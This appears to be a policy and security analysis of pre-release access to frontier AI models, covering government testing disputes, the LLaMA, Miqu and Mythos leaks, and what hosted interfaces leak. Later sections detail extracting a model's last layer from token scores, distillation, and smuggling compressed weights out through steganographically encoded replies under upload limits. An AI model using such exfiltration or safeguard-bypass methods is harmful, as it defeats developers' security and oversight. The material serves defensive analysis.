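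On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked both OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from British testers until the US government had reviewed them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* reported that a British official had confirmed the request to Bloomberg. The request makes the officials' suspicion that Washington was behind Anthropic's earlier decision more plausible, but does not prove it.

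A senior American official told Politico that this had been the policy "with every new frontier model that comes out". AISI's test of Astra seems inconsistent with that policy unless the American review came first. Both could have happened before launch, since Altman says that OpenAI submitted Astra to the US process and the British say they tested it before release. If the American review did come first, the request concerned the order in which governments see a model, and might delay British testers by weeks without denying them access. But AISI did not get Mythos 5.1 before its launch, so the delay excluded it from pre-launch testing of that model.

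The policy lasted only a few weeks after it became public. In October Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, announced that AISI would keep its access to the most powerful models before release. Narayan had lobbied for the change, according to a Telegraph report cited by NDTV Profit, and he said a recent summit with King Charles had helped bring ministers and technology executives together. The Indian Express noted that ministers never confirmed that AISI had lost access more widely.

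Narayan would not promise that the arrangement would last. He said countries that rely on other people's technology have to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". The British government did not publish terms, so it is unclear whether American testers still go first. It also did not say whether AISI would use an endpoint or hold a copy. The episode offers a small clue, because the whole argument was about the supply of new models, which a developer can refuse under either arrangement, and neither side mentioned getting back any copy that AISI already held.

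### How many governments should see a model first?

The official American reason for going first was to secure US systems before sharing models with partners. A model that finds unknown flaws in widely used software helps anyone who has it attack that software until the flaws are fixed. Each government that tests such a model also accumulates a list of unfixed flaws, and a leak of that list could do serious damage even if the model stayed secure.

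Reed, the columnist in Semafor's piece on the framework, argues that its real use is to give the US government a head start in cyber attack as well as defence, and that a government would want to keep such an advantage private. Officials are less likely to advertise this motive. A head start is worth less if several governments have it. The anonymous official's other explanation, that these are American companies, is at least consistent with that motive.

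A US-first rule could also harm security. Many countries run the same software, so if the US government learns of a flaw in Windows and Microsoft repairs it, British users benefit too. But government departments also run their own systems, which only they can check. Narayan said that two British pilots had used frontier AI to find more than 1,000 potential vulnerabilities. Under a US-first rule, such work would start later in Britain, while attackers might not wait. iTnews' *Security leaders say lift export controls for Anthropic's Mythos-class models* reported that security specialists made a similar complaint about the June restrictions, saying that limits on access put defenders at a disadvantage.

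Models can also harm other governments that have had no chance to test them. The day before Politico's report, Australian officials disclosed that an OpenAI agent had broken into a government health data portal in June, according to CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*. In reply to the White House request, the British government said such risks "do not stop at national borders". The European Commission had objected to the June restrictions on similar grounds, warning that security measures should not discriminate against partners. The Commission had announced its agreement with Anthropic for access to Mythos only on 1 June. PPC Land's account of that agreement does not specify what form the access would take.

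The argument for keeping the model from AISI is weaker than the argument for keeping it from thousands of foreign businesses. AISI is a small group of identifiable people who test models under agreements with the developers. Excluding them does little to secure an American power station, and it removes a second chance to find a danger that the first testers missed. The loss is larger because the American testing body has much less funding and has stopped publishing its findings. The US government could reasonably ask for a short head start on models with new cyberattack abilities, but it has not explained why a friendly government's testers should wait until American systems are secure, which could take indefinitely long.

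The official reasons for the September request concerned what people could do with the models, not the security of the weights. The June restrictions also followed a problem of use. American officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way to get around a model's safeguards. The executive order comes closer to weight security, since one of its general aims is to protect American intellectual property from theft by adversaries, and it calls for insider-risk rules for the US government's own access.

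If AISI had been asking for copies of the weights, a request to withhold them on security grounds would have been easy to defend in public, but nobody made that argument. The most likely explanation is that AISI uses hosted access, so there was no British copy to worry about. The officials may instead have preferred not to discuss how an ally stores the models it tests.

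## Which restricted models have leaked, and is the period before launch riskier?

Outsiders have published the weights of at least two language models whose developers had given copies only to chosen recipients: Meta's LLaMA in 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral, nicknamed Miqu, in 2024. Claude Mythos Preview leaked twice in 2026, but the first leak was of information about the model and the second was of access to it. Its partners had hosted access, and nobody has reported a theft of its weights.

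### LLaMA, February 2023

When Meta announced LLaMA, a 65-billion-parameter model, researchers could request a copy through Meta's GitHub page. Meta said it wanted to help them make language models more robust and reduce known faults such as bias and toxic language. The files Meta sent to approved researchers were on BitTorrent within days.

Reports of the LLaMA leak differ on details. ETCentric's *Senators Question Meta Platforms About Recent LLaMA Leak* adds the anonymous message board 4chan to the route. VentureBeat dates the leak to March, which fits if Meta announced the model in late February. ETCentric also says Meta open-sourced the model, but people had to apply for it, which is why it could leak.

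On 6 June 2023, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, who led a U.S. Senate subcommittee on privacy and technology, wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, and questioned whether the spread of LLaMA's weights was really a leak. They put the word "leak" in quotation marks and argued that Meta had given the model out with so little protection that it should have expected the files to spread. They asked how many researchers Meta had approved, how it had vetted them, and what it had done to prevent copying. They also asked whether Meta had considered offering an API or letting researchers run the model in a restricted environment that Meta provided, either of which would have kept the weights on Meta's machines.

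The senators accepted that a full copy allows kinds of research and testing that are harder with a closed model such as GPT-4. But they complained that Meta had apparently not weighed this benefit against the chance of a leak. They found that the paper and documentation Meta published with the model did not discuss the ethics of releasing it.

The leak changed who could use LLaMA more than how the model behaved. In the senators' comparison, ChatGPT refused to write a note from someone pretending to be a person's son in need of money, and LLaMA wrote it. An approved researcher could have got the same note without the leak, since Meta had built in few refusals. The misuse the senators could cite by June was mostly minor, such as generating Tinder profiles and conversations. They worried more about future fraud and spam, and about Meta no longer being able to correct the model. Stanford researchers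 took down Alpaca, a chatbot they had built from LLaMA, soon after release because it gave false answers, but nobody could take down LLaMA after the leak.

Zuckerberg declined to comment on the letter but reaffirmed Meta's commitment to open science. Later in June, VentureBeat reported that Meta was preparing to make LLaMA available for commercial use. The senators had noted that Meta's chief AI scientist considered open models key to the company's commercial success. A company with that strategy loses much less from a leak than one that sells access to a secret model, so Meta's response is a poor guide to how much a leak would harm Anthropic or OpenAI.

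### Miqu, January 2024

Around 28 January 2024, a user named Miqu Dev posted files called miqu-1-70b on Hugging Face, and an anonymous user linked to them on 4chan the same day. People who tried the model found it very good, and VentureBeat reported that it came close to GPT-4, then the leading model, on one benchmark. Its prompt format matched that of Mistral's models, and some guessed that the name stood for "Mistral quantised". Quantising a model means storing its weights as less precise numbers, which makes the files smaller and lets them run on cheaper hardware but usually makes the model somewhat worse.

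Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, confirmed the guess within days, writing that "an over-enthusiastic employee of one of our early access customers" had leaked the model. The copy was quantised and carried a watermark, a hidden mark that lets a developer recognise its own model. Mistral had retrained the model from Meta's Llama 2 so that it could quickly start working with a few selected customers. The main training had finished on the day Mistral released its first language model, so the leaked model was already old.

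This is the closest known case to the leak a frontier developer would fear when giving weights to a business. An employee of a legitimate customer published the customer's copy. The customer's security may have been excellent, because an employee with permission to use the files doesn't need to break into anything. The watermark did not stop the leak either. Mensch may have used it to trace the copy, but he did not say so.

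He also said that Mistral had distributed the model "quite openly", which suggests that several customers had copies. An unnamed commenter on Hugging Face claimed that Mistral had given partners only the quantised version. The claim is unverified, but it is consistent with other users in the thread repeatedly asking Mistral to publish the full-precision original, which they would have had no reason to do if the leaker had posted it. One of them pointed out that converting the quantised weights back to full precision does not restore the lost quality. If the commenter was right, Mistral limited its loss by giving partners only a lower-quality copy.

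The loss was still considerable. The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse* reported that the leaked model equalled or beat Mixtral, the best model Mistral had openly released, in most early tests by users. Another commenter on Hugging Face claimed to be running it on a rented server for $30 a month, with answers to short questions in under a minute. A thief would need a far more powerful server to run a 2026 frontier model well, but Miqu shows that a model with compressed weights can run on less hardware than one might expect.

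Mensch responded with a joke, commenting under the upload that the poster "might consider attribution". The files were still available when VentureBeat published its story, and The Decoder saw no sign that Mistral planned to have them removed. Removal would have achieved little by then, since anybody who wanted a copy could already have one. Many commenters in the thread praised how Mistral handled the leak, but one objected that people were celebrating a stolen model. He added that an early-access model might have had serious faults, which could be why Mistral had not released it. The same concern applies to any leak before launch, because the developer may not have finished checking the model.

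### Claude Mythos Preview, March and April 2026

The first Mythos leak came from Anthropic's own website. *Anthropic left details of an unreleased model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic kept drafts, images and documents for the site in a central store that required no login. The publishing software made each file public unless somebody marked it private, and Anthropic's staff had apparently not marked them all. Anyone who knew how to send the right request could find and open the files. Alexandre Pauwels, a security researcher at Cambridge whom Fortune asked to check, counted close to 3,000 unpublished items.

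One of the items was a draft announcement of the model, in which Anthropic named it Claude Mythos, reported that training was complete, and described it as far ahead of any other model in cyber capabilities. The draft also set out a plan to let defenders use the model first. Nolan (2026) reported on 26 March, in *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing 'step change' in capabilities*, that when Fortune asked about the draft, Anthropic confirmed that early-access customers were already trying the model. Anthropic closed the store that day and attributed the leak to human error. It said the material did not involve its core infrastructure, AI systems or customer data.

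Readers of the draft could not run the model, but they learned that it was worth stealing and that people outside the company already had logins to it, 12 days before Anthropic announced either fact. Fortune (2026) reported that within the same week Anthropic also exposed around 500,000 lines of source code for Claude Code, its coding tool. This second lapse exposed no weights, because Claude Code sends requests to a model that runs elsewhere.

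The April leak let outsiders use Mythos Preview. Nearly all public information about it comes from one report, Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026), which relied on documents and a person who asked not to be named. A handful of people in a private online forum gained access to the model on 7 April, the day Anthropic announced it. They gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration, so their access is fairly well established. The account of how they got it relies more on the unnamed person.

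According to the passages of Bloomberg's report quoted on Slashdot, the forum was a Discord channel whose members hunt for information about unreleased models. They run automated searches of poorly secured sites for details that Anthropic and other developers have left there. One member had access through a job at an Anthropic contractor. The group guessed the address of Mythos from the format Anthropic had used for other models' addresses, which a data breach at Mercor, an AI training startup, had revealed.

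The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* (2026) emphasizes the guessed address, while TechRadar emphasizes the person who had permission to use Anthropic's models for evaluation work on behalf of another company. To prevent a repeat, an address should be useless without a login, and a login should work only for the models it covers. If the contractor's login covered Mythos, the failure was that an authorised person let others in. If it covered only older models, Anthropic or the contractor failed to check permissions for each model separately, and any other contractor with a login might have done the same. Neither article makes clear which models the login covered.

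The accounts also differ on the group's access to other unreleased Anthropic models. The Decoder reports the source as saying that the group has access to several, whereas TechRadar says that it had previously accessed some. In both versions the weakness was older than Mythos Preview, so it would be wrong to blame the leak only on a rushed launch.

The group used the model regularly but not for cybersecurity, according to *Anthropic's Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026), a Reuters story carried by Arab News. The Decoder mentions that the group used it to build simple websites. The only evidence for this restraint is the group's own account, and no outsider has published logs that would confirm it. David Lindner, the security chief who thought a leak inevitable, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that if a random Discord forum could get in, China already had. His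 reasoning is plausible for use of the model, since a state could also recruit a contractor's employee. But it isn't evidence that China got in, and it has no bearing on the weights, which the Discord group never reached.

Anthropic told CBS News (*Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model*) that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a contractor's environment and had found no breach beyond that environment. It does not appear to have published the outcome. Anthropic's wording suggests that it learned of the intrusion from journalists, two weeks after the intrusion began. On 23 April Quiroz-Gutierrez wrote that the group reportedly still had access. A developer can end hosted access in seconds, but only after it notices a problem.

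Systems run by partners also failed in a different way that year. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that a misunderstanding with Irregular, which ran the test environments, left them connected to the internet, and that Anthropic's models then entered the real systems of three organisations. *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* (Muncaster, 2026) reports a fourth case. None of these incidents involved weight theft. In the first three, no model copied itself out, and the tests ran on machines with no connection to Anthropic's sensitive internal systems. However, members of the U.S. House of Representatives complained to Anthropic that the earliest incident had gone undetected for about three months. The theft of a login stored in such an environment might go unnoticed for as long.

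### Why the time before launch might be riskier

The claim that the period before launch is riskier can mean that a given week before launch is more dangerous than a given week after it, or that the whole period carries more risk than the rest of the model's life. The second claim is much stronger because the rest of the model's life is usually far longer. The answer can also depend on whether the concern is the weights, use of the model or information about it.

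The period before launch may be riskier because the work is rushed. Many outside tests last only a few days, and in that time somebody has to create accounts, set their permissions, connect the tester's software and agree on who is monitoring. The misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular is the kind of error one would expect under these conditions, though Anthropic did not blame time pressure. There is less evidence that haste caused the leaks. Miqu had been with customers for some time, the Discord group exploited an existing contractor's access, and Anthropic's website exposed the draft because of a default setting that had been there all along. Some of these leaks involved carelessness, but of a kind that persists for years.

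A better argument that the period before launch is riskier is that developers try to match a model's protection to its abilities, but measure many of those abilities only when training is nearly over. Anthropic explained after the July incidents that safety testing takes place before a model's release "precisely because we don't yet know what it is capable of". Until the results are in, the weights may be protected by defences designed for the previous model.

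Mythos Preview seems to be an example of a model that was at greater risk before launch. It was in the later stages of training in February 2026, and early-access customers were using it by 26 March. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) dates the company's emergency security programme to early April. By then Anthropic had concluded that its exposure was growing faster than its defences, and that Mythos was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers. It reduced the number of human and automated accounts with standing access to systems that hold weights. It also set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default, which makes it harder to send out a large file. About 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy work, and most teams met their targets only by early summer.

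For some weeks, outsiders were using an Anthropic model that the company would soon regard as a target for capable attackers, and the hardening had not begun. OpenAI followed a similar order when it tightened protection of Astra's checkpoints. This is the most persuasive evidence that the weights themselves are in more danger before launch. But neither company said that an attacker had come close to taking them, and a company that discloses its security fixes can look less secure than one that doesn't.

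This danger would have existed even if no customer had a login, because the weights were on Anthropic's clusters with whatever protection the clusters had in March. Keeping testers out would not have made the clusters safer, and it might have delayed the discovery that they needed better protection, because outside testers help establish what a model can do. If the argument is right, it supports measuring dangerous abilities earlier in training, or protecting every new model as though it had them, more than it supports keeping outsiders away.

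Sharing does add risk when the shared version has fewer safeguards. Anthropic's generally released models run behind classifiers, separate programs that check requests and answers and block prohibited activity such as writing malware. Anthropic says that cyber evaluators and some early-access partners use versions with those safeguards reduced. A stolen login to such a version is much more useful to a criminal than a login to the public product. Abuse is also harder to spot, because a tester trying to break into a practice system sends requests that look like an attacker's.

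Reduced safeguards matter less for weight theft than they seem to, because the classifiers are not part of the weights and a thief who copies the files gets a model without them anyway. The weights do include the effects of the model's training to refuse. Developers sometimes test "helpful-only" versions that never had most of this training, and stealing one would save the thief the effort of removing it. The models in the July incidents had lost their classifiers but kept their safety training.

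The remaining argument is that a model is worth most to a rival or a spy while nobody else has anything like it. If Mythos really was far ahead in cyberattack skills in March 2026, a copy stolen then would have given the thief months of advantage, and one stolen a year later might have given very little. The Miqu leak is consistent with this, since Mensch could joke about a model he considered obsolete.

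Launching a closed model does little to the value of its weights, however, because customers can use the model but only the developer and its hosts can copy it. The weights lose value when competitors catch up, which may happen many months later. A login for a secret model loses value abruptly at launch, because anybody can then buy one. So does inside information such as a draft announcement, which is hardly worth leaking once the announcement is out.

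Unreleased models attract unauthorised users who would lose interest after launch. The members of the Discord group collected such models, apparently out of curiosity, and people like them have no reason to attack an endpoint that they could use for the price of a subscription. These intruders are probably less dangerous than a foreign intelligence service, but there may be many more of them, and they have time to try every address.

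### Why it might be safer

A hosted model runs on fewer machines before launch, because serving a dozen partners takes less hardware than serving the public. After launch, a popular model usually needs copies in several data centres, each with its own staff. Developers don't publish how many copies they run at any stage, so the size of the difference is unknown.

Suppose, as an invented example, that a model sits in two data centres for the five weeks before launch and in ten for the following year. That makes 10 data-centre-weeks before launch and 520 after it. If every data centre were equally likely to leak its copy in any given week, about 98% of the risk would come after launch. Each site would have to be five times as vulnerable for a week before launch to be as dangerous as a week after it, and 52 times as vulnerable for the whole five weeks to be as dangerous as the whole year.

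A fivefold difference is plausible for a model whose protection was still catching up with its abilities. A 52-fold difference is hard to believe unless the developer has made a serious mistake. On these numbers, the window before launch could easily be riskier per week while adding little to the total risk. Real figures could change this result a great deal. An unfinished model exists in many checkpoints besides the final version, and the developer's researchers may have wider access to them than they later have to the production system. A longer window also weakens the comparison. Tech Brew (2026) reported that Anthropic never intended to make Mythos Preview generally available, so that model could spend its whole life in restricted use.

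Early users are also few and known to the developer, which can require them to meet security standards, watch each account and ask questions if one behaves oddly. Mistral had only a few selected customers, and within days Mensch could say that a customer's employee was responsible for the leak. Meta may have had more trouble tracing its leak, since senators who wrote to it three months later were still asking how many researchers had received the files. Early users may not always be few, though, given Lindner's guess at the number of people with access to Mythos Preview. Nor are they always known, since the Discord group got in through a contractor that was not on anybody's list of partners.

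After launch, people the developer does not know can misuse a model without needing a leak. According to the first Nolan article on Mythos, a Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude Code, a public product, in a campaign to infiltrate about 30 organisations before Anthropic detected it. Anthropic then spent ten days investigating and banning accounts, but an attacker whose account is closed can try to open another.

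Public release of Fable 5 in 2026 brought similar problems. Nolan (2026) reports that the White House shut down Anthropic's model after a warning from Amazon, whose researchers had used a series of prompts to get information about cyberattacks that the model was supposed to withhold. Semafor reported that the US government suspected a Chinese-linked group of using the same method, but the evidence for this was unclear, and Anthropic said the White House had never raised Chinese access with it. According to a person familiar with the company's side of the dispute, it had 90 minutes to withdraw the model, and it switched off access for everybody. If only 50 partners had been using the model, the company could have phoned each of them. Launch therefore probably increases the danger of harmful use, although this is partly offset because early versions have fewer safeguards.

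### What the timing of the known cases suggests

Only one of the four leaks described above clearly revealed a model that its developer was about to announce, so the word "unreleased" can be misleading if read as "secret".

| Leak | When it happened | Access arrangement | What got out |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | Days after the announcement | Delivered weights | The full weights |
| Miqu | Months after training, with no announcement that the public recognised | Delivered weights | A compressed copy of the weights |
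| Mythos, March | 12 days before the announcement | Hosted access | Information |
| Mythos, April | The day of the announcement | Hosted access | Use of the model |

Meta and Anthropic had already announced their models when outsiders obtained LLaMA's weights and access to Mythos Preview. Potential thieves can learn from an announcement what to look for, and a developer may also admit more users at once after making one. Either could explain why these leaks came so soon afterwards. But the Discord group was already hunting for unreleased models, and Fortune had published the name Mythos in March. The group might have got in a week earlier if it had tried, but whether it did is unreported.

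Keeping a model's existence secret offers some protection, but probably not much once many people are testing it. It also hides the model from people who might object to how its developer shares it. The senators could question Meta's decisions because Meta had published them.

How outsiders got access explains the weight leaks better than timing relative to launch does. Both models whose weights leaked were on recipients' machines, while neither Mythos leak exposed the weights, although Mythos was far more valuable. Four leaks are too few for statistics, and the developers differed in their attitudes to openness as well as in how they gave access. The pattern is still credible because someone with only a login has no weight files to upload.

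The person who caused the leak also usually had authorized access. A customer's employee posted Miqu, and a contractor's worker helped the Discord group. The LLaMA files went only to approved researchers, so one of them most likely posted the model or let somebody else copy it. None of these leaks required an attack on the developer's own network. For a developer worried about the period before launch, the number of people at each partner who can reach the model is more useful to know than the number of partners.

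### Why nobody can compare the rates

Testing whether the period before launch is riskier would require comparing incident rates before and after launch. Each rate needs a count of incidents and a measure of exposure, such as the number of copies or accounts multiplied by the days they existed. Developers don't publish either figure. They have described some incidents in detail, usually after a journalist found out or a competitor disclosed something similar. For example, Anthropic began reviewing its 141,006 test runs only after OpenAI had reported the break-in at Hugging Face.

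The publicly known cases are a biased sample. Journalists will write about a Discord group getting hold of a secret model, but rarely about a stolen password for a model anyone can buy, which makes the period before launch look riskier than it is. Leaks posted on BitTorrent or Hugging Face are also easy to notice, while a government that stole weights would have every reason to use them quietly. The lack of reported thefts from closed developers could therefore mean either that nobody has succeeded or that the thefts went undetected.

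A developer's private records would be more useful than anything now public, though even they would be incomplete. Anthropic took about three months to notice the first evaluation incident and apparently two weeks to notice the Discord group. If developers reported each confirmed case of unauthorised access, with its date relative to launch and the number of accounts open at the time, outsiders could at least work out whether such access happens at a higher rate before launch. Thefts of weights are so rare, or so well hidden, that comparing their rates before and after launch may remain impossible.

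## What can be taken through a hosted interface?

Someone with only a login cannot copy the weight file, but every answer carries some information about the model. How much depends on what the endpoint provides. Most customers get text, while testers may also get the model's scores for possible next words, a way to fine-tune it, or the values it computes internally.

### Text

Transcripts show what a model can do, and a rival can use them to train another model. They may also contain pieces of the original model's training data. *Beyond Indistinguishability* (2026) deals with attackers who use an ordinary interface to make a model reproduce protected passages exactly or almost exactly. For an unreleased model, that could reveal which material the developer trained it on.

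Asking the model for its weights does not reveal them, because the software behind the endpoint never includes them in an answer. An attacker who has taken over the server can change that software.

### Token scores and the last layer

A language model writes one token at a time. Before each one, it gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities. Some interfaces return the logarithms of these probabilities for the most likely tokens. Testers want these log probabilities because they make measurements less noisy, as Charnock and colleagues note. In 2024, two groups of researchers showed that log probabilities also reveal part of the model.

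A language model's last layer multiplies a list of numbers, called the hidden state, by a matrix, W, that has one row for each token in the vocabulary. The length of the hidden state is the model's hidden dimension, or width. If the width is 4,096 and the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, the model produces 100,000 scores from only 4,096 numbers. Every list of scores is a weighted sum of the same 4,096 columns of W, so all the lists lie in a 4,096-dimensional slice of a 100,000-dimensional space, as the points on a tabletop lie in a two-dimensional slice of a room.

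An attacker can work out a model's width from the scores it returns. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, sent random prompts to a model and stacked the resulting lists of scores in a table. Once the table holds as many independent lists as the model's width, every new list is a mixture of the earlier ones, so the number of independent lists equals the width. Rounding errors make extra lists look independent, so the researchers looked for the point where the strength of the independent directions drops sharply. For Pythia-1.4B, an open model with a width of 2,048, the drop came at 2,047.

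An attacker can also recover the last layer from the same table, but only up to multiplication by an unknown matrix. Let Q be the table, W the last layer's weights and H the hidden states, so that Q = WH. The attacker sees only Q, and (WG)(G⁻¹H) gives the same Q for any invertible square matrix G. The attacker therefore recovers WG without knowing G, which has about 17 million entries at a width of 4,096.

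Commercial interfaces did not return full lists of scores. OpenAI's returned the five most likely tokens with their probabilities, but it also let customers add a bias to any token's score. The researchers pushed four tokens at a time into the top five alongside a fixed reference token, corrected for the bias, and repeated this until they had scores for every token. They could also do this without probabilities, by finding how much bias it took to make the model switch to a given token, but this needed more queries.

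| OpenAI model | Hidden dimension | Cost of finding it | Cost of the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI approved the experiments beforehand, confirmed that the widths were right, and asked Carlini and colleagues not to publish those of the GPT-3.5 models. *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2024) reports an independent discovery of the same weakness and estimates the width of gpt-3.5-turbo at about 4,096, for less than $1,000 in queries. OpenAI and Google then changed their interfaces to block the attack or make it more expensive. Carlini and colleagues suggested, as one defence, refusing requests that use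 both the bias and the probabilities, because the attack costs a tenth as much with both.

The stolen matrix is a small part of the model. A matrix of 4,096 by 100,000 has about 410 million weights, which is 0.6% of a model with 70 billion parameters and 0.04% of one with a trillion. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend the attack to earlier layers, because those layers are not linear. The attack does expose weights in the strict sense, but nobody can run a model with only these. A rival mostly gains information, since the model's width is a clue to its total size. Developers often keep that size secret, and it might be especially interesting for a model they have not announced.

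Later work recovered more, at a much higher price. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2025), in *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature*, used the fact that most models scale the hidden state to a fixed length just before the last layer. The scaled states lie on a sphere, which the last layer stretches and rotates into a many-dimensional ellipse. Fitting that ellipse to enough outputs removes much of the ambiguity that G leaves. They did this for a model with one million parameters. At OpenAI's prices in September 2025, collecting the outputs would have cost about $1,000 for babbage-002, $150,000 for gpt-3.5-turbo and $16 million for a 70-billion-parameter model priced like GPT-4 Turbo. They extrapolate that fitting the ellipse for the last of these would take thousands of years with their method, but advise treating that estimate cautiously.

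It is unclear how many interfaces still return scores. Finlayson and colleagues wrote in 2025 that OpenAI was the only major commercial provider to do so, and only for a few models, but *What do your logits know?* (Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues, 2026) says that many frontier interfaces expose the top 20. The 2024 attack needs scores for the same few thousand tokens on every prompt, so 20 would not be enough unless the attacker could also choose which tokens' scores are returned. An evaluator with grey-box access may get more than the public does, so a developer could reopen a route for testers that it has closed to customers.

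Scores can also leak what someone else put into the model. Fedzechkina and colleagues at Apple showed pictures to three open models and asked questions such as whether there was a blue sphere. From the top scores for the one-word answer, they could often work out the sphere's size and material, which the question had not mentioned. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025) describes an attacker who uses token probabilities to reconstruct a hidden prompt. This could expose the private instructions a developer adds to each request, but not the weights.

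### Fine-tuning, activations and gradients

When a tester fine-tunes a hosted model, the developer trains a copy on the tester's data and serves it through an endpoint, but the altered weights stay on the developer's machines. The tester can then use a model that may have lost its refusals, and learns how easily they can be removed. Charnock and colleagues warn that an evaluator who can fine-tune a model and access its safety classifiers could learn ways around them that would help attackers if they leaked.

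Hurel and colleagues rate permission to change a model's internals as the riskiest kind of access, because someone could remove safeguards or plant a hidden trigger that affects every later user. A developer can largely avoid this by giving each tester a separate copy and deleting it afterwards. The remaining danger is that the altered copy behaves badly while it exists, which is a problem with how the model is used.

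Access to activations makes weights easier to steal. The 2024 attack recovers weights only in scrambled form because the attacker doesn't know the hidden states. If an interface returned the hidden states H along with the scores Q, the attacker could solve Q = WH for W exactly. The same algebra works on any linear step inside the model if the interface returns both the step's input and output. An interface that returns activations only at the boundaries between layers reveals less, because the computation between them includes nonlinear steps.

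Gradients also help an attacker copy a model. According to Carlini and colleagues, Milli and colleagues showed in 2019 that an attacker who could see the gradients of a simple two-layer network could copy it almost exactly. Such methods did not scale to production language models, which are vastly larger and have components the methods cannot handle. No one in these results rebuilt a whole frontier model from its activations and gradients, but the mathematical grounds for ruling this out are weaker than they are for text outputs. Interfaces built for white-box testing can limit what they return for this reason.

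### Distillation

A rival can distil a model using only its answers. *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (2025) describes writing prompts that exercise the abilities of interest, collecting the answers, and training another model on the prompt-answer pairs. *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026) traces the idea to Tramèr and colleagues, who in 2016 copied decision trees and other small models with a moderate number of queries. In 2020 Krishna and colleagues copied language classifiers by sending them random text.

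Distillation is probably the largest loss that a hosted interface allows. However, Brown, Rivera and colleagues note in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) that a distilled copy usually falls well short of the original.

Evidence of the extent of distillation is limited, given how much attention it gets. Hurel and colleagues do not say how many queries their DeepSeek example involved, and OpenAI's statement does not establish how much of DeepSeek's ability came from OpenAI's models.

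Prices give a rough idea of how much output an early-access programme could produce. At $125 per million tokens, Project Glasswing's $100 million in credits would have bought 800 billion tokens if spent entirely on output. Partners must have spent much of the money on the code they sent in, but even a tenth of the credits would have bought 80 billion tokens from a model competitors could not buy. A partner that wanted to distil Mythos would have a head start of months on everyone outside the programme, and its large bills would look normal.

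Evaluators collect much less text. An evaluator that made 10,000 runs of 10,000 tokens each would collect 100 million tokens, about a thousandth of the 80 billion. But that text is unusually useful for training another model. Evaluators set hard tasks, often use versions with fewer safeguards, and may see the raw reasoning, as METR did with GPT-5.6 Sol. A model trained on reasoning can learn the steps as well as the answers. A log of successful attacks on practice systems would be good training material for someone who wanted a hacking tool.

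The log also already consists of prompts paired with answers, which is the form distillation needs. Anyone who stole it could skip the first two steps of distillation and would never send a query, so the developer's monitoring would detect nothing and cancelling the evaluator's key would not help.

Hurel and colleagues recommend a strict ban on "distillation-style" logging during evaluations, along with rules on how evaluators store transcripts. A literal ban would be hard to follow, because evaluators need records to check their results and to defend them when a developer objects. Limiting how long they keep transcripts, and on which machines, is more realistic. Watching for suspicious patterns of queries would be less useful, because testers deliberately send unusual queries.

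### Sending the weights out as answers

An attacker who already controls the server that holds the weights can also copy them out through the hosted interface. The attacker opens ordinary accounts, asks ordinary questions, and makes the server hide pieces of the weight file in its replies. This avoids sending a huge file to an unfamiliar address, which a developer may block or notice.

Model weights are hard to steal because, as Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* points out, they are extremely large compared with most secrets, such as emails or source code. A developer can therefore cap the amount of data that leaves the machines holding the weights. A cap set near what customers need slows theft of the weights, and customers hardly notice it.

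A model with a trillion parameters, stored at 8 bits each, takes up 1 terabyte, or a trillion bytes. If the server is allowed to send a million tokens a minute, at about 2 bytes a token, it can send about 2 million bytes a minute. Sending the whole file would then take 500,000 minutes, or about 347 days.

This estimate assumes that every token encodes weight data, which would turn the replies into gibberish. A careful attacker would hide the data in readable replies. Where two words fit equally well, choosing one can stand for 0 and the other for 1. At one hidden bit per token, the transfer would take 16 times as long, or about 15 years.

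Compression reduces the amount of data a thief has to take. Brown and colleagues found that a thief can compress weights much further than a developer would, because the thief can repair the model before running it. They compressed Qwen2-1.5B, a small open model, to 1.15 bits per parameter, then restored it with a little further training, and lost only 1.6% in accuracy on a standard test of knowledge. They describe this as 16-fold compression and suggest that 100-fold may be possible for larger models. They started from 16 bits per parameter, so the gain over an 8-bit file is half as large.

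| Bits per parameter | File size | Every token carries weights | One hidden bit per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1,000 GB | 347 days | 15 years |
| 1 | 125 GB | 43 days | 1.9 years |
| 0.16 | 20 GB | 7 days | 111 days |

The bottom row is speculative. Brown and colleagues base their hope of such extreme compression on how closely the compressed weights of a 70-billion-parameter model matched the originals. Restoring that model and testing it would give stronger evidence.

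A slower theft gives the developer more chances to notice. Brown and colleagues model the attacker's chance of success as (1 − p)^T, where p is the chance of detection on any one day and T is the number of days. If p were an illustrative 1%, a 347-day theft would succeed about 3% of the time, a 43-day theft 65% and a 7-day theft 93%. An output limit that seems adequate for uncompressed weights may therefore do little to prevent the theft of compressed ones unless the developer also has a good chance of detecting the attack.

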